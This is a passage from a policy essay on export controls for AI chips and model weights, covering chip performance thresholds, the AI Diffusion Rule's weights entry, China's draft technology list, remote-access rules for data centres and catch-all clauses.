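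Bernstein's case therefore offers an argument against licensing AI models but no binding precedent. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, while nobody can read billions of weights as a statement of ideas. But someone may publish weights to share research. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. The Ninth Circuit's complaints suggest these might include a deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a judge.

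The 56-bit threshold is still on the list. Mass-market products mostly avoid its strictest requirements through a separate entry, and publicly available encryption code can fall outside the EAR, although BIS still requires notice of unusual cryptography. The old limits caused harm even after the government dropped them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which developers had never removed. Defenders could argue that the limits gave intelligence agencies several more years of readable messages, but the agencies keep the value of those years secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the harm.

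### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common control lists, added entries for hacking tools. European companies had been selling spying software to repressive governments. The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either take or change data or make a program run instructions from outside. The entries controlled the systems and software for creating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

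This time the list described what the software did instead of setting a number such as a key length. Security researchers objected that the description also covered their work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it, and the same code would help an attacker. BIS received more than 260 comments on the rules it proposed in May 2015 to implement the entries. Researchers feared that they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software company, and international firms feared that they would need one for discussions among their own staff. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

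BIS never adopted that version. The United States renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the entries for systems and software to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. BIS adopted the revised controls in October 2021 and added a licence exception. The exception's conditions include who the recipient is and whether the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

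The entries became workable only after the drafters added tests of purpose, recipient and knowledge. A rule that listed AI models able to find software flaws would have the same difficulty, because a hospital's security team and an attacker would both use that ability. As with a compute threshold, covering too many models matters much less if the government only wants to know which models have the ability than if it requires a licence every time.

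### AI chips

Chips are much easier to describe. In October 2022 BIS created entry 3A090, which covered chips that met two main conditions. A chip's processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, which matters because companies train large models on thousands of connected chips.

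Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (312 × 16 = 4,992) and exchanges data at exactly 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions and needed a licence for China. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a connection of only 400 GB/s. The A800 met only the processing condition, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. Nvidia also made the H800, a similarly modified version of its faster H100.

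In October 2023, BIS (2023) rewrote the entry, dropping the connection speed and keeping the processing measure, now called total processing performance (TPP). A TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip in the stricter of two tiers. BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, partly to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead. The A800, whose TPP was still 4,992, now needed a licence. Its area of 826 square millimetres gave it a performance density of about 6.0.

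Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. The lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell just outside both definitions, because its TPP was 2,368 and its density was about 2.9. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for customers. BIS dealt with the H20 in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia instead of changing the list.

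The current licensing policy for China uses a different kind of threshold, which determines how BIS reviews licence applications. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s still need a licence, but BIS will consider applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. More powerful chips keep the presumption of denial. The A800, which needed no licence in 2022 and faced near-certain refusal in 2023, is below both limits and would now be eligible for case-by-case review.

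| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Meets October 2022 test | Meets October 2023 test | Below January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,039 | No | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | No | No | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

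The performance figures come from Nvidia's specifications, those for the A100 and A800 from the versions with 80 gigabytes of memory.

A company that designs a chip to fall below a threshold is obeying the law, and the result is harmless if the threshold measures what matters. Connection speed mattered less than BIS had hoped. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had written software to use the slower connections efficiently. Under the first version of the entry, China had about a year to buy such chips.

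BIS seems to have drawn the 2026 limits around existing products. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS also made the limits harder to exploit with a new design by requiring that a chip was commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. The applicant must explain any change in the chip's specifications, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. BIS also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number that customers in the United States have received for use in the United States.

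These conditions make the rule less certain and less automatic than a simple threshold, and they may still allow too much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that, in the short term, H200 sales help Chinese firms make up for their shortage of computing power for training frontier models. BIS can use the measurements to identify chips similar to an H200, but whether China should have them is a policy decision.

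### ECCN 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule added 4E091, the first entry for model weights on the US list. Its threshold of 10^26 operations included later training, such as fine-tuning, but excluded data collection and preparation. BIS placed the entry in the technology group, though elsewhere in the rule it described AI models as software programs.

BIS controlled the weights instead of the architecture or supporting code because others can often find the architecture in publications or reconstruct it, but they can't produce comparable weights without running thousands of advanced chips for months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available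 from foreign developers.

The entry required a licence to export weights to any foreign destination. BIS would normally refuse, on the grounds that even one diversion could put a model permanently in the wrong hands. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries receive weights almost anywhere outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, if they met security requirements. The entry also covered closed models that foreign developers had trained on advanced chips made with American technology. But BIS put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a foreign hacker could still ask a covered model for help without receiving its weights.

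BIS exempted published weights because it knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, open models' benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed their risks. It also let people train published models further without the resulting models becoming controlled, up to 2 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 percent of a changing benchmark, whichever was higher.

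That benchmark, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, also set the limit of the exemption for weaker closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. If someone published a model whose capabilities took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the effective threshold for closed models would rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, and a company could fine-tune published weights with up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

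This was a clever way to avoid obsolescence, since the threshold would rise without a new rule whenever open models improved. But it made the threshold depend on the least cautious capable developer anywhere in the world. A Chinese company could have loosened American controls by publishing its best model. The benchmark was also harder to apply than a fixed threshold. The number of operations "needed" to match a published model falls as training methods improve, and the figure has to be estimated because it describes a training run that has not happened. A developer with an unusually efficient method might use fewer operations than the benchmark and still produce a more capable model, which would be exempt.

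Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS for a decision, and the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to help judge capability. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal rescission in November 2026 removed 4E091 but kept a few parts of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, including the worldwide reach of the control over foreign-made advanced chips. 4E091 therefore provides evidence about how to draft an entry for models, but not about whether the classification process would have worked, companies would have complied or officials could have enforced the rule.

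### China's draft list

China is now considering similar controls. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026).

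Parameter count is a weak measure of capability, but it is easier to enforce than a limit on training compute. An inspector who has the weights can count the parameters, but can't determine from the weights how many operations went into training. However, a parameter threshold gives developers an obvious way to avoid the rule, which is to build a slightly smaller model and train it longer.

The draft treats access much as 4E091 did. A ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Technology Catalogue* (2026) that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as a technology export, but offering foreigners the same model through an app or programming interface would not. Installation in a company's own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence.

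The two governments differ slightly on open models. China would exclude technology that is already public, and give automatic licences to companies that want to publish restricted technology in future. The spokesperson said approval would be nearly immediate once a company filed. Licensing would therefore add little delay, but unlike the American exclusion, it would require a filing, from which officials would learn of a release.

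Some of the draft's entries describe dangerous functions instead of size. China would ban the export of technology for using AI to create and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for using AI to find vulnerabilities. The restriction has the same problem as the intrusion-software entries, because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. The ministry says that most of the proposed entries, across all three fields, have specific technical indicators and that it will remove outdated technologies from the list. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register covered exports in advance, including the recipient, destination and intended use, so officials will have some information about actual transfers when they settle the thresholds.

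### What makes a listed item controllable

Lists suit companies that want to obey the law and can measure their products. A chip designer can calculate TPP before manufacturing anything, and a sales department can apply the result to every order without guessing what each customer intends. The regulator can act without first finding evidence of planned misuse. The calculations can still be difficult. In 2023, BIS received complaints that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the first chip rule. It disagreed but simplified the calculation.

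Clear notice also gives buyers time to stock up before a rule takes effect. When some companies wanted longer to prepare for the chip rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Each update to a threshold brings the same problem, because a regulator that consults widely on the change also warns the people it wants to stop. The problem is smaller for a threshold on training a model, because a developer can't stockpile training runs, though it can hurry to start one.

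Thresholds do not help once a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers then lose control of the weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced lithography is the best example. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine is about the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million, and needs spare parts and specialist engineers. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship one to China. A list entry is easy to apply because there is one seller and few machines, and a stolen machine would soon need ASML's help.

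Even this control has limits. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet made working chips. The control has delayed China's chipmaking by years, which may be all a government wants from it.

Only a few companies can make frontier models, as with lithography machines. But a copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing, can be sent abroad as quickly as any other file, and works without further support from the developer. An entry like 4E091 could work only while every company with comparable weights kept them secret and secure. The chips needed to train the next model are easier to control, since a few factories make them and each buyer needs thousands. BIS therefore designed its controls on weights and chips to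 work together, so that a country that could not obtain the weights would also have trouble training its own model.

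## End-use controls and rules on deployments

A list entry applies to an Nvidia H200 chip whatever the buyer plans to do with it. An end-use control can require a licence to ship the chip to a Norwegian data centre that rents computing power to Chinese AI companies, but not to ship it to a weather service in the next town. The exporter usually has to ask the customer how the chip will be used, and the customer may lie or later change plans.

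### What a seller must find out

Most end-use controls in the EAR apply only if the seller knows of the forbidden use. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the regulations, explains how much a seller must investigate. Unless there are warning signs, a seller may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check it. Typical signs include a product that does not suit the buyer's business, a customer who turns down routine installation and training, or a freight company named as the final destination. A seller who notices one must ask questions and hold the sale until the answers make sense. The guidance also tells firms not to "self-blind". BIS can treat a firm as knowing of a forbidden use if, for example, a manager orders the sales staff never to ask what customers want the chips for.

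This approach puts little burden on ordinary trade, but it favours buyers who can lie convincingly about their plans. BIS has reversed it for some chips. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, often can't tell what a design is for. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries have had to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless BIS trusts the designer or there is other evidence. For example, an approved packaging company could confirm that a chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, so the foundry could rely on a third party's count instead of the designer's word about future use. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS narrowed these exceptions in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

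Duties also continue after the sale, and they apply to more people than buyers who change an item's use. A more general prohibition covers anyone who sells, finances, services or uses an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so a repair firm or a bank can break export law without exporting anything.

### The Entity List and its affiliates rule

End-user controls are simpler for the seller, who can compare a customer's name with a list. A committee of several government departments adds a party to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the party is acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Sellers need a licence to supply many listed parties, such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, with anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods labelled EAR99. A listed party can ask to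 be removed, and BIS estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare.

The list can block a harmless purchase by a listed company and miss a dangerous purchase by an unlisted one. Subsidiaries can also stay off it for years. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

BIS tried to solve this with the half-ownership test in its affiliates rule of September 2025. The rule counted indirect holdings and added listed parties' stakes together, so it covered a company if one listed party owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent. An exporter that knew a customer had a listed owner also had to find out the size of the stake, and needed a licence if it could not.

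The rule applied for about six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it as part of a trade truce with China, and the Federal Register (2025) dates the original suspension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the two-month extension to the truce. As of December 2026, then, a listed parent is a warning sign but does not by itself create a licence requirement for an unlisted subsidiary. The restrictions will return in January unless BIS acts again.

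Advanced chips are subject to a separate ownership test that applies even to companies that are not on any list. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply these chips to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The test covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company even if the subsidiary has never done anything suspicious. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* notes that BIS first wrote the test as an end-user control, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips,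 and BIS confirmed a year later that it did.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace customers' ownership up to the ultimate beneficial owner. That can be slow, but a company register usually lists the owner, whereas no record exists of how a customer will use a chip.

BIS also relaxes controls based on where a company is headquartered. Its new licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and the three other countries with a high risk of diversion exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

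### Renting the chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy an H200 but could rent thousands of them from a data centre in Malaysia without one. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a 2009 BIS opinion left data centres free to sell computing power over a network to customers in places where the chips themselves would need a licence. A large business grew around this gap. Loans to data-centre companies in Asia-Pacific rose from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, according to Bloomberg figures in Faisal (2026), *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. Chinese companies were important customers, though not the only ones.

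The remote-access rule, now section 744.24 of the EAR, closes much of this gap without classifying chip rental as an export. The exporter needs a licence only if it knows at the time of the transaction that the chip is for a data centre serving companies from the embargoed countries or Macau on a significant scale. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, in one data centre or across several "linked data centers". BIS reviews applications case by case.

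An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them cross the threshold. It takes 2,404 of the older A100s. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model have a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold.

However, TPP measures how fast chips can work, and the threshold does not limit how long a customer may use them. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks on its 2,048 chips. A customer renting 757 chips of the same speed would stay just below the threshold and could do that much computing in about five months. The threshold therefore slows down a patient customer without stopping it, although the delay matters in a fast-moving field and today's largest models need far more computing power than V3 did.

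The headquarters test is the same as the one for buying chips. It also covers computing power that a Chinese company gets through a third party, as Park (2026) notes in *US Takes Aim at Southeast Asian Data Centres*. Otherwise, a shell company in Dubai could rent the chips and pass on the access. A company can still move its headquarters, as the AI agent developer Manus did when it left China for Singapore in 2025. Officials would then have to decide whether the move was real.

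The seller's knowledge is harder to establish than the chip's performance, and BIS has again reversed the default. According to Faisal, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre can't or won't disclose its ownership. The presumption does not help when a data centre discloses its owners but lies about its customers.

Suppose a Norwegian company bought 2,000 H200s in 2025 to serve Norwegian banks, and in 2027 it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. The original seller did nothing wrong, because it knew of no forbidden use when it sold them, but the Norwegian company now needs a licence for the change. If it had sold the data centre in the meantime, the new owner would need the licence. A licence would also be required if another company had built the chips into a foreign-made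 server. The EAR normally do not cover foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exception does not apply here.

Data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. BIS says those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a business that must buy new chips every few years, but it may matter less to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out. In May, BIS had told legitimate operators that they could keep using their chips "until further notice". Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, so operators may also dispute what the law required of them before November.

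Wiley judges that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. Customers below the threshold can still rent freely. A data centre in Virginia also appears to be outside the rule if its chips have never left the United States, because they have not been exported and the EAR define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country.

Lenders have begun to pass the duty to borrowers by contract. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, reports that Citi and JPMorgan added export-control terms to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a former supplier of Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of diverting chips. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that the clause makes the borrower responsible for compliance and could let the banks declare a default. Within days of the rule taking effect, four loans worth $7.8 billion in total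 faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The banks can put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia that American inspectors rarely visit. But some of the delayed projects may be lawful, and bankers who are unsure what a rule means have good reason to wait.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the next video in a social media feed. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models that could help with weapons or cyber-espionage.

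The distinction still has to be written down, and recommenders are becoming harder to describe. In 2024, researchers at Meta presented a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that borrowed its basic design from language models. A definition based on architecture might exclude such a system or include a language model. A definition based on purpose is closer to what BIS cares about, but someone has to determine the purpose. Park reports that the exemption applies only under certain conditions, which may help with the wording but can't remove the need to check how a system is used.

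End-use rules are hard to verify for a company like ByteDance, which needs recommenders for its video apps and also develops large language models. If it rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia and says that they will recommend videos, that may be true at first, but it could be training a language model on them within days. The data centre's operator can see how many chips are running, how much electricity they draw and how much data moves between them, which might be enough to expose a crude lie. To be confident about what the chips are computing, the operator would probably have to inspect the customer's software, which few customers would allow and many cloud companies promise not to do. The chips' seller would have even less information and would be relying on what ByteDance had told the operator.

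BIS faced a similar problem with the H200-class chips that it made eligible for sale to China in January 2026. A laboratory tests the chips and can check their speed in an afternoon, but the conditions on users, published in the Federal Register, rely on what companies report. The company receiving the chips must screen its customers rigorously to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must give BIS a list of remote users connected with China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The list's accuracy depends on the company that compiled it, and it may be out of date a month later.

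A use-based rule therefore needs a definition of each use and someone who can verify the actual use. The exemption is still worth having if the alternative is to require a licence for every online shop's data centre. But it gives a company that wants to train a language model a good reason to misstate the purpose of its project.

### Who knows how a model is used

Like a chip, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use. Suppose a hospital sends patients' symptoms to a model and asks which patient a doctor should see first. The developer receives a few lines of text that could equally have come from a nursing student or a novelist. The hospital knows that the patients are real and that a nurse will act on the answer. It can also require a second opinion or stop using the model for children. A rule meant to prevent bad triage would naturally put most of the duties on the hospital.

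Article 25 of the EU's AI Act moves duties along the supply chain for this reason. If a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the company legally becomes the provider, even if someone else built the system. An employer that turns a general chat assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to manage its risks, document how it works and have it assessed. The original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but must still give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical help.

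This is close to what section 744.24 does when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer. In both cases the law does not hold the first supplier responsible for a use it did not plan, and puts the main duty on whoever made the change. Just as an exporter relies on what people say, the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the original provider has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one, it does not have to hand over the documentation. Careful lawyers will put that prohibition into every contract, and the employer that ignores it will have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. However, developers of general-purpose models must separately give some documentation to companies that build on those models.

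Nvidia usually can't see how a chip is used or turn it off after selling it, whereas the developer of a hosted model receives every request and can close an account within minutes. The developer may misunderstand a single request, but it can notice patterns across thousands of customers that no hospital or app firm would see. There is a good case for leaving some duties with such a developer even after a customer has changed the use, though the case is much weaker for a developer that has published its model's weights.

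The main argument for deployment rules is that they target harm more precisely. A model that is safe enough to suggest film titles may not be safe enough to rank patients. A deployment rule can require an assessment from the hospital without requiring one from the film website. It can also cover a new use that appears years after the model's release.

Critics can reply that such rules depend on customers telling the truth, and that the customers who matter most have the most reason to lie. Anthropic has had this problem with its own restrictions. In September 2025, the same month as the affiliates rule, it barred companies from its services if they were more than half-owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. That test can't do much about customers who give false names, and five months later Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent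 accounts to extract answers from its models to train their own.

A false end-use statement can still help the authorities, because lying about an export's end use is itself an offence and may be easier to prove than the harm that followed. A chip smuggler also needs millions of dollars, a company that looks real and preferably a building that an inspector could visit. By contrast, a person misusing a hosted model may need only an email address and a payment card, and can open another account when the developer closes the first.

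Deployment rules should therefore work best on organisations with a reputation to lose and little reason to hide what they are doing. A hospital may be careless with a model, but it will normally admit that it uses one, and a regulator can then inspect the triage desk. The man who broke into the clinic would have been much harder to catch this way. He signed up for a coding assistant and asked it about code, so he might have truthfully completed a form about his intended use.

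## Catch-all clauses and letters to single companies

An item list can only cover the dangerous things its writers have thought of. Governments added catch-all clauses after finding that weapons programmes had bought much of what they needed from outside the lists. The Commerce Department official Brian Nilsson wrote in *“Catch All” Controls* (2000) that the United States first applied these controls to nuclear programmes in the early 1980s. It expanded them when officials learned, around the time of the Gulf War, that Iraq had used low-grade civilian goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

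In December 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, it promised to require licences for exports that might help someone develop missiles or chemical and biological weapons. Some of the companies supplying such weapons programmes were well known. The Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* gave the example of MBB, a German defence company that had helped Iraq make missiles.

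The initiative also made it easier to lift controls on other trade. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By then, more than 95 percent of American exports were unlisted EAR99 items. According to Nilsson, officials could stop licensing ordinary goods because the catch-all still let them block the rare dangerous sale.

### Knowledge and notice

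Sections 744.2 to 744.4 of the EAR cover nuclear activities, missiles and some drones, and chemical and biological weapons. An exporter needs a licence for anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods such as screws, if it knows that the item will be used directly or indirectly for one of these purposes. BIS can also impose the requirement by notifying the exporter. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* allows BIS to tell an exporter that a sale needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. BIS doesn't have to show that the exporter knew of the risk. An exporter that knows its item will be used for one of these purposes needs a licence even if BIS hasn't notified it.

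Later clauses added military uses. BIS widened the military-use clause for China, Russia and Venezuela in 2020 and adopted a presumption of denial, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Amends EAR's Nuclear-Related Categories for EEI Filing and Military End Users* (2020). BIS created the military-intelligence clause in January 2021, according to its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024).

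| Clause | Items covered | Forbidden ends | Duty of an exporter who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR 744.2 to 744.4 | Anything subject to the EAR | Nuclear activities, missiles, chemical and biological weapons | Get a licence |
| EAR 744.21 | For China, only items on a special list | Military uses and users in certain countries | Get a licence |
| EAR 744.22 | Anything subject to the EAR | Military intelligence in certain countries | Get a licence |
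| EU dual-use regulation, Article 4 | Any unlisted dual-use item | The same kinds of weapons, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods | Tell the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence |

A companion rule, section 744.6, applies to Americans' conduct even when they use nothing that the EAR control. Officials wrote it long before language models existed, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that an American who used an AI model of any origin to help develop a biological weapon anywhere in the world would break the rule.

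The "high probability" test in the definition of knowledge has been in American law on foreign bribery since 1988 and in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog. A company that pays an agent an enormous commission without asking where the money goes is in much the same position as one that ships lasers to a bakery without asking why. The Commerce Department uses nearly the same words in its rules for companies that receive chip subsidies, in eCFR's *Knowingly*, so drafters can reuse the test in a new field.

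Under BIS guidance, a seller who asks about a warning sign and can't explain it can either drop the sale or send BIS all the relevant information and wait. A seller who goes ahead risks having its suspicion treated as knowledge. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as the company's knowledge, so a sales representative who keeps quiet about an odd conversation may make the firm liable.

BIS had 12 warning signs on its list in 2004 and 29 by September 2025, though it later suspended the 29th. Most of the additions concern chips, and some are very specific. For example, if a bridge or tunnel connects a customer's building to an advanced chip factory, the seller must normally treat the two as one facility.

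BIS once tried to make the test clearer. In *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), it proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", as judged by a reasonable person. Exporters who reported their warning signs and how they had resolved them would have been protected from penalties (a "safe harbour") if BIS agreed or chose not to respond. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

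Exporters objected to the plan in 18 comments, nine of them from associations. They said that BIS was changing the standard while claiming to clarify it, and that few firms would use such a complicated safe harbour. Some thought applying for a licence would be quicker. BIS (2006) withdrew the proposal, so the older, vaguer wording is still in force. Companies may prefer a vague rule they are used to over a clear one that could apply to them more often.

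### Letters to one company

Nilsson traced the "informed" process to exporters' complaint that they did not know which foreign buyers worried the government. BIS could answer a company's question about a customer by letter, or publish the customer's name. The Entity List began in 1997 as a public notice of this kind.

A letter is much faster than a change to the regulations. Under the nuclear clause, a senior official can give notice orally, so long as a signed letter follows within two working days. Letters are also private, and the public usually learns of one because a publicly traded recipient has to tell investors or because somebody talks to a reporter. Export law lets BIS issue public rules without asking for comments first, but outsiders can still read a published rule and point out its mistakes.

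BIS has used letters repeatedly for chips and chipmaking equipment. In September 2020 it wrote to suppliers of SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, about the risk of military use, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that, with immediate effect, it needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia told investors that it could lose about $400 million of sales that quarter. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, which make chipmaking equipment, received letters about advanced Chinese factories around the same time. BIS followed the letters with public rules on 7 October.

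These letters worked as emergency measures. A company that read a draft rule in August could have shipped many chips by October, so there was good reason for speed and secrecy, and the secrecy did not last long. But the letter to Nvidia had little in common with the service Nilsson described. It covered two products, and any future Nvidia chip of roughly the A100's performance, for two countries, rather than warning the company about a particular customer. This made it an unpublished list entry that applied to one company.

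In 2025 BIS sent letters without following them with public rules. After the April letter on the H20, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. That summer the government changed course and began to license the chip for China. In late May BIS wrote to the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Cadence and Synopsys, again because of military risk in China. It withdrew those letters on 2 July as part of a trade deal, though the risk that Chinese engineers would use the software for weapons is unlikely to have changed much by then. BIS appears to have used the same power in its letter of 12 June 2026 about two of Anthropic's models.

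### How governments use catch-alls in practice

Figures on catch-alls are scarce. While preparing its 2004 proposal, BIS found that 149 businesses and other bodies had applied the year before for licences that depended on knowledge of an end use or end user. That is a tiny share of American exporters, but the clauses may also have stopped other sales. BIS expected a company with suspicions either to apply for a licence or to give up the sale, and nobody counts the sales given up.

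The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) values individual licences for "other/non-listed items" in 2024 at €3.2 billion, or 9 percent of all individual licences. Member states refused 487 applications in total, but the Commission does not say how many of those refusals were made under catch-all clauses. The figures therefore can't show how often the clauses stopped a dangerous sale.

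EU countries also apply the clause differently. Article 4 lets each state extend the duty to exporters who merely have "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists 16 of the 27 members as having done so, including Belgium, where only some regions have. Germany, France and the Netherlands are among the other 11. The 2022 *Information Note* listed eight, including the Netherlands. Some of the increase comes from better reporting, because the 2022 table left out Italy's rule, which dates from 2018.

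A German firm and an Austrian firm with the same doubts about the same customer can therefore have different duties. Exporters have to learn more than the written law. Global Trade Review's *New EU dual-use goods regulations present headache for exporters* advises companies to find out which governments habitually impose catch-alls on their products.

Such differences can push trade towards another supplier. If Austria stops a sale of unlisted pumps, the buyer can try a country whose officials see no problem and don't require a licence. EU states share information on refusals and consult one another about essentially identical sales. This helps within the EU but doesn't stop a supplier in a country with no catch-all, so Nilsson wanted all responsible countries to adopt one. A refusal may still be worthwhile if the next supplier is slower or worse.

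Large firms find the clause easier to apply. They can pay for ownership databases and compliance staff, and they are more likely to have heard of the rule. SIPRI warns that some companies and researchers who handle AI models may not realise they are exporters. But small firms use the system too. BIS thought up to 106 of its 149 applicants might be small, though that count included every firm it could not show to be large. Under its 2004 proposal, BIS would have expected a deeper inquiry from a manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. That seems a sensible way to divide the work between an AI developer and a small app firm.

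Poitevin (2009), in *The «catch-all clause», an instrument to fight proliferation*, concluded that catch-alls had made more work for governments and exporters but had let authorities keep up with rapid technological change and stop unwanted exports. Nilsson also acknowledged that catch-alls burden government and industry. Neither estimates how many weapons programmes catch-alls delayed, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

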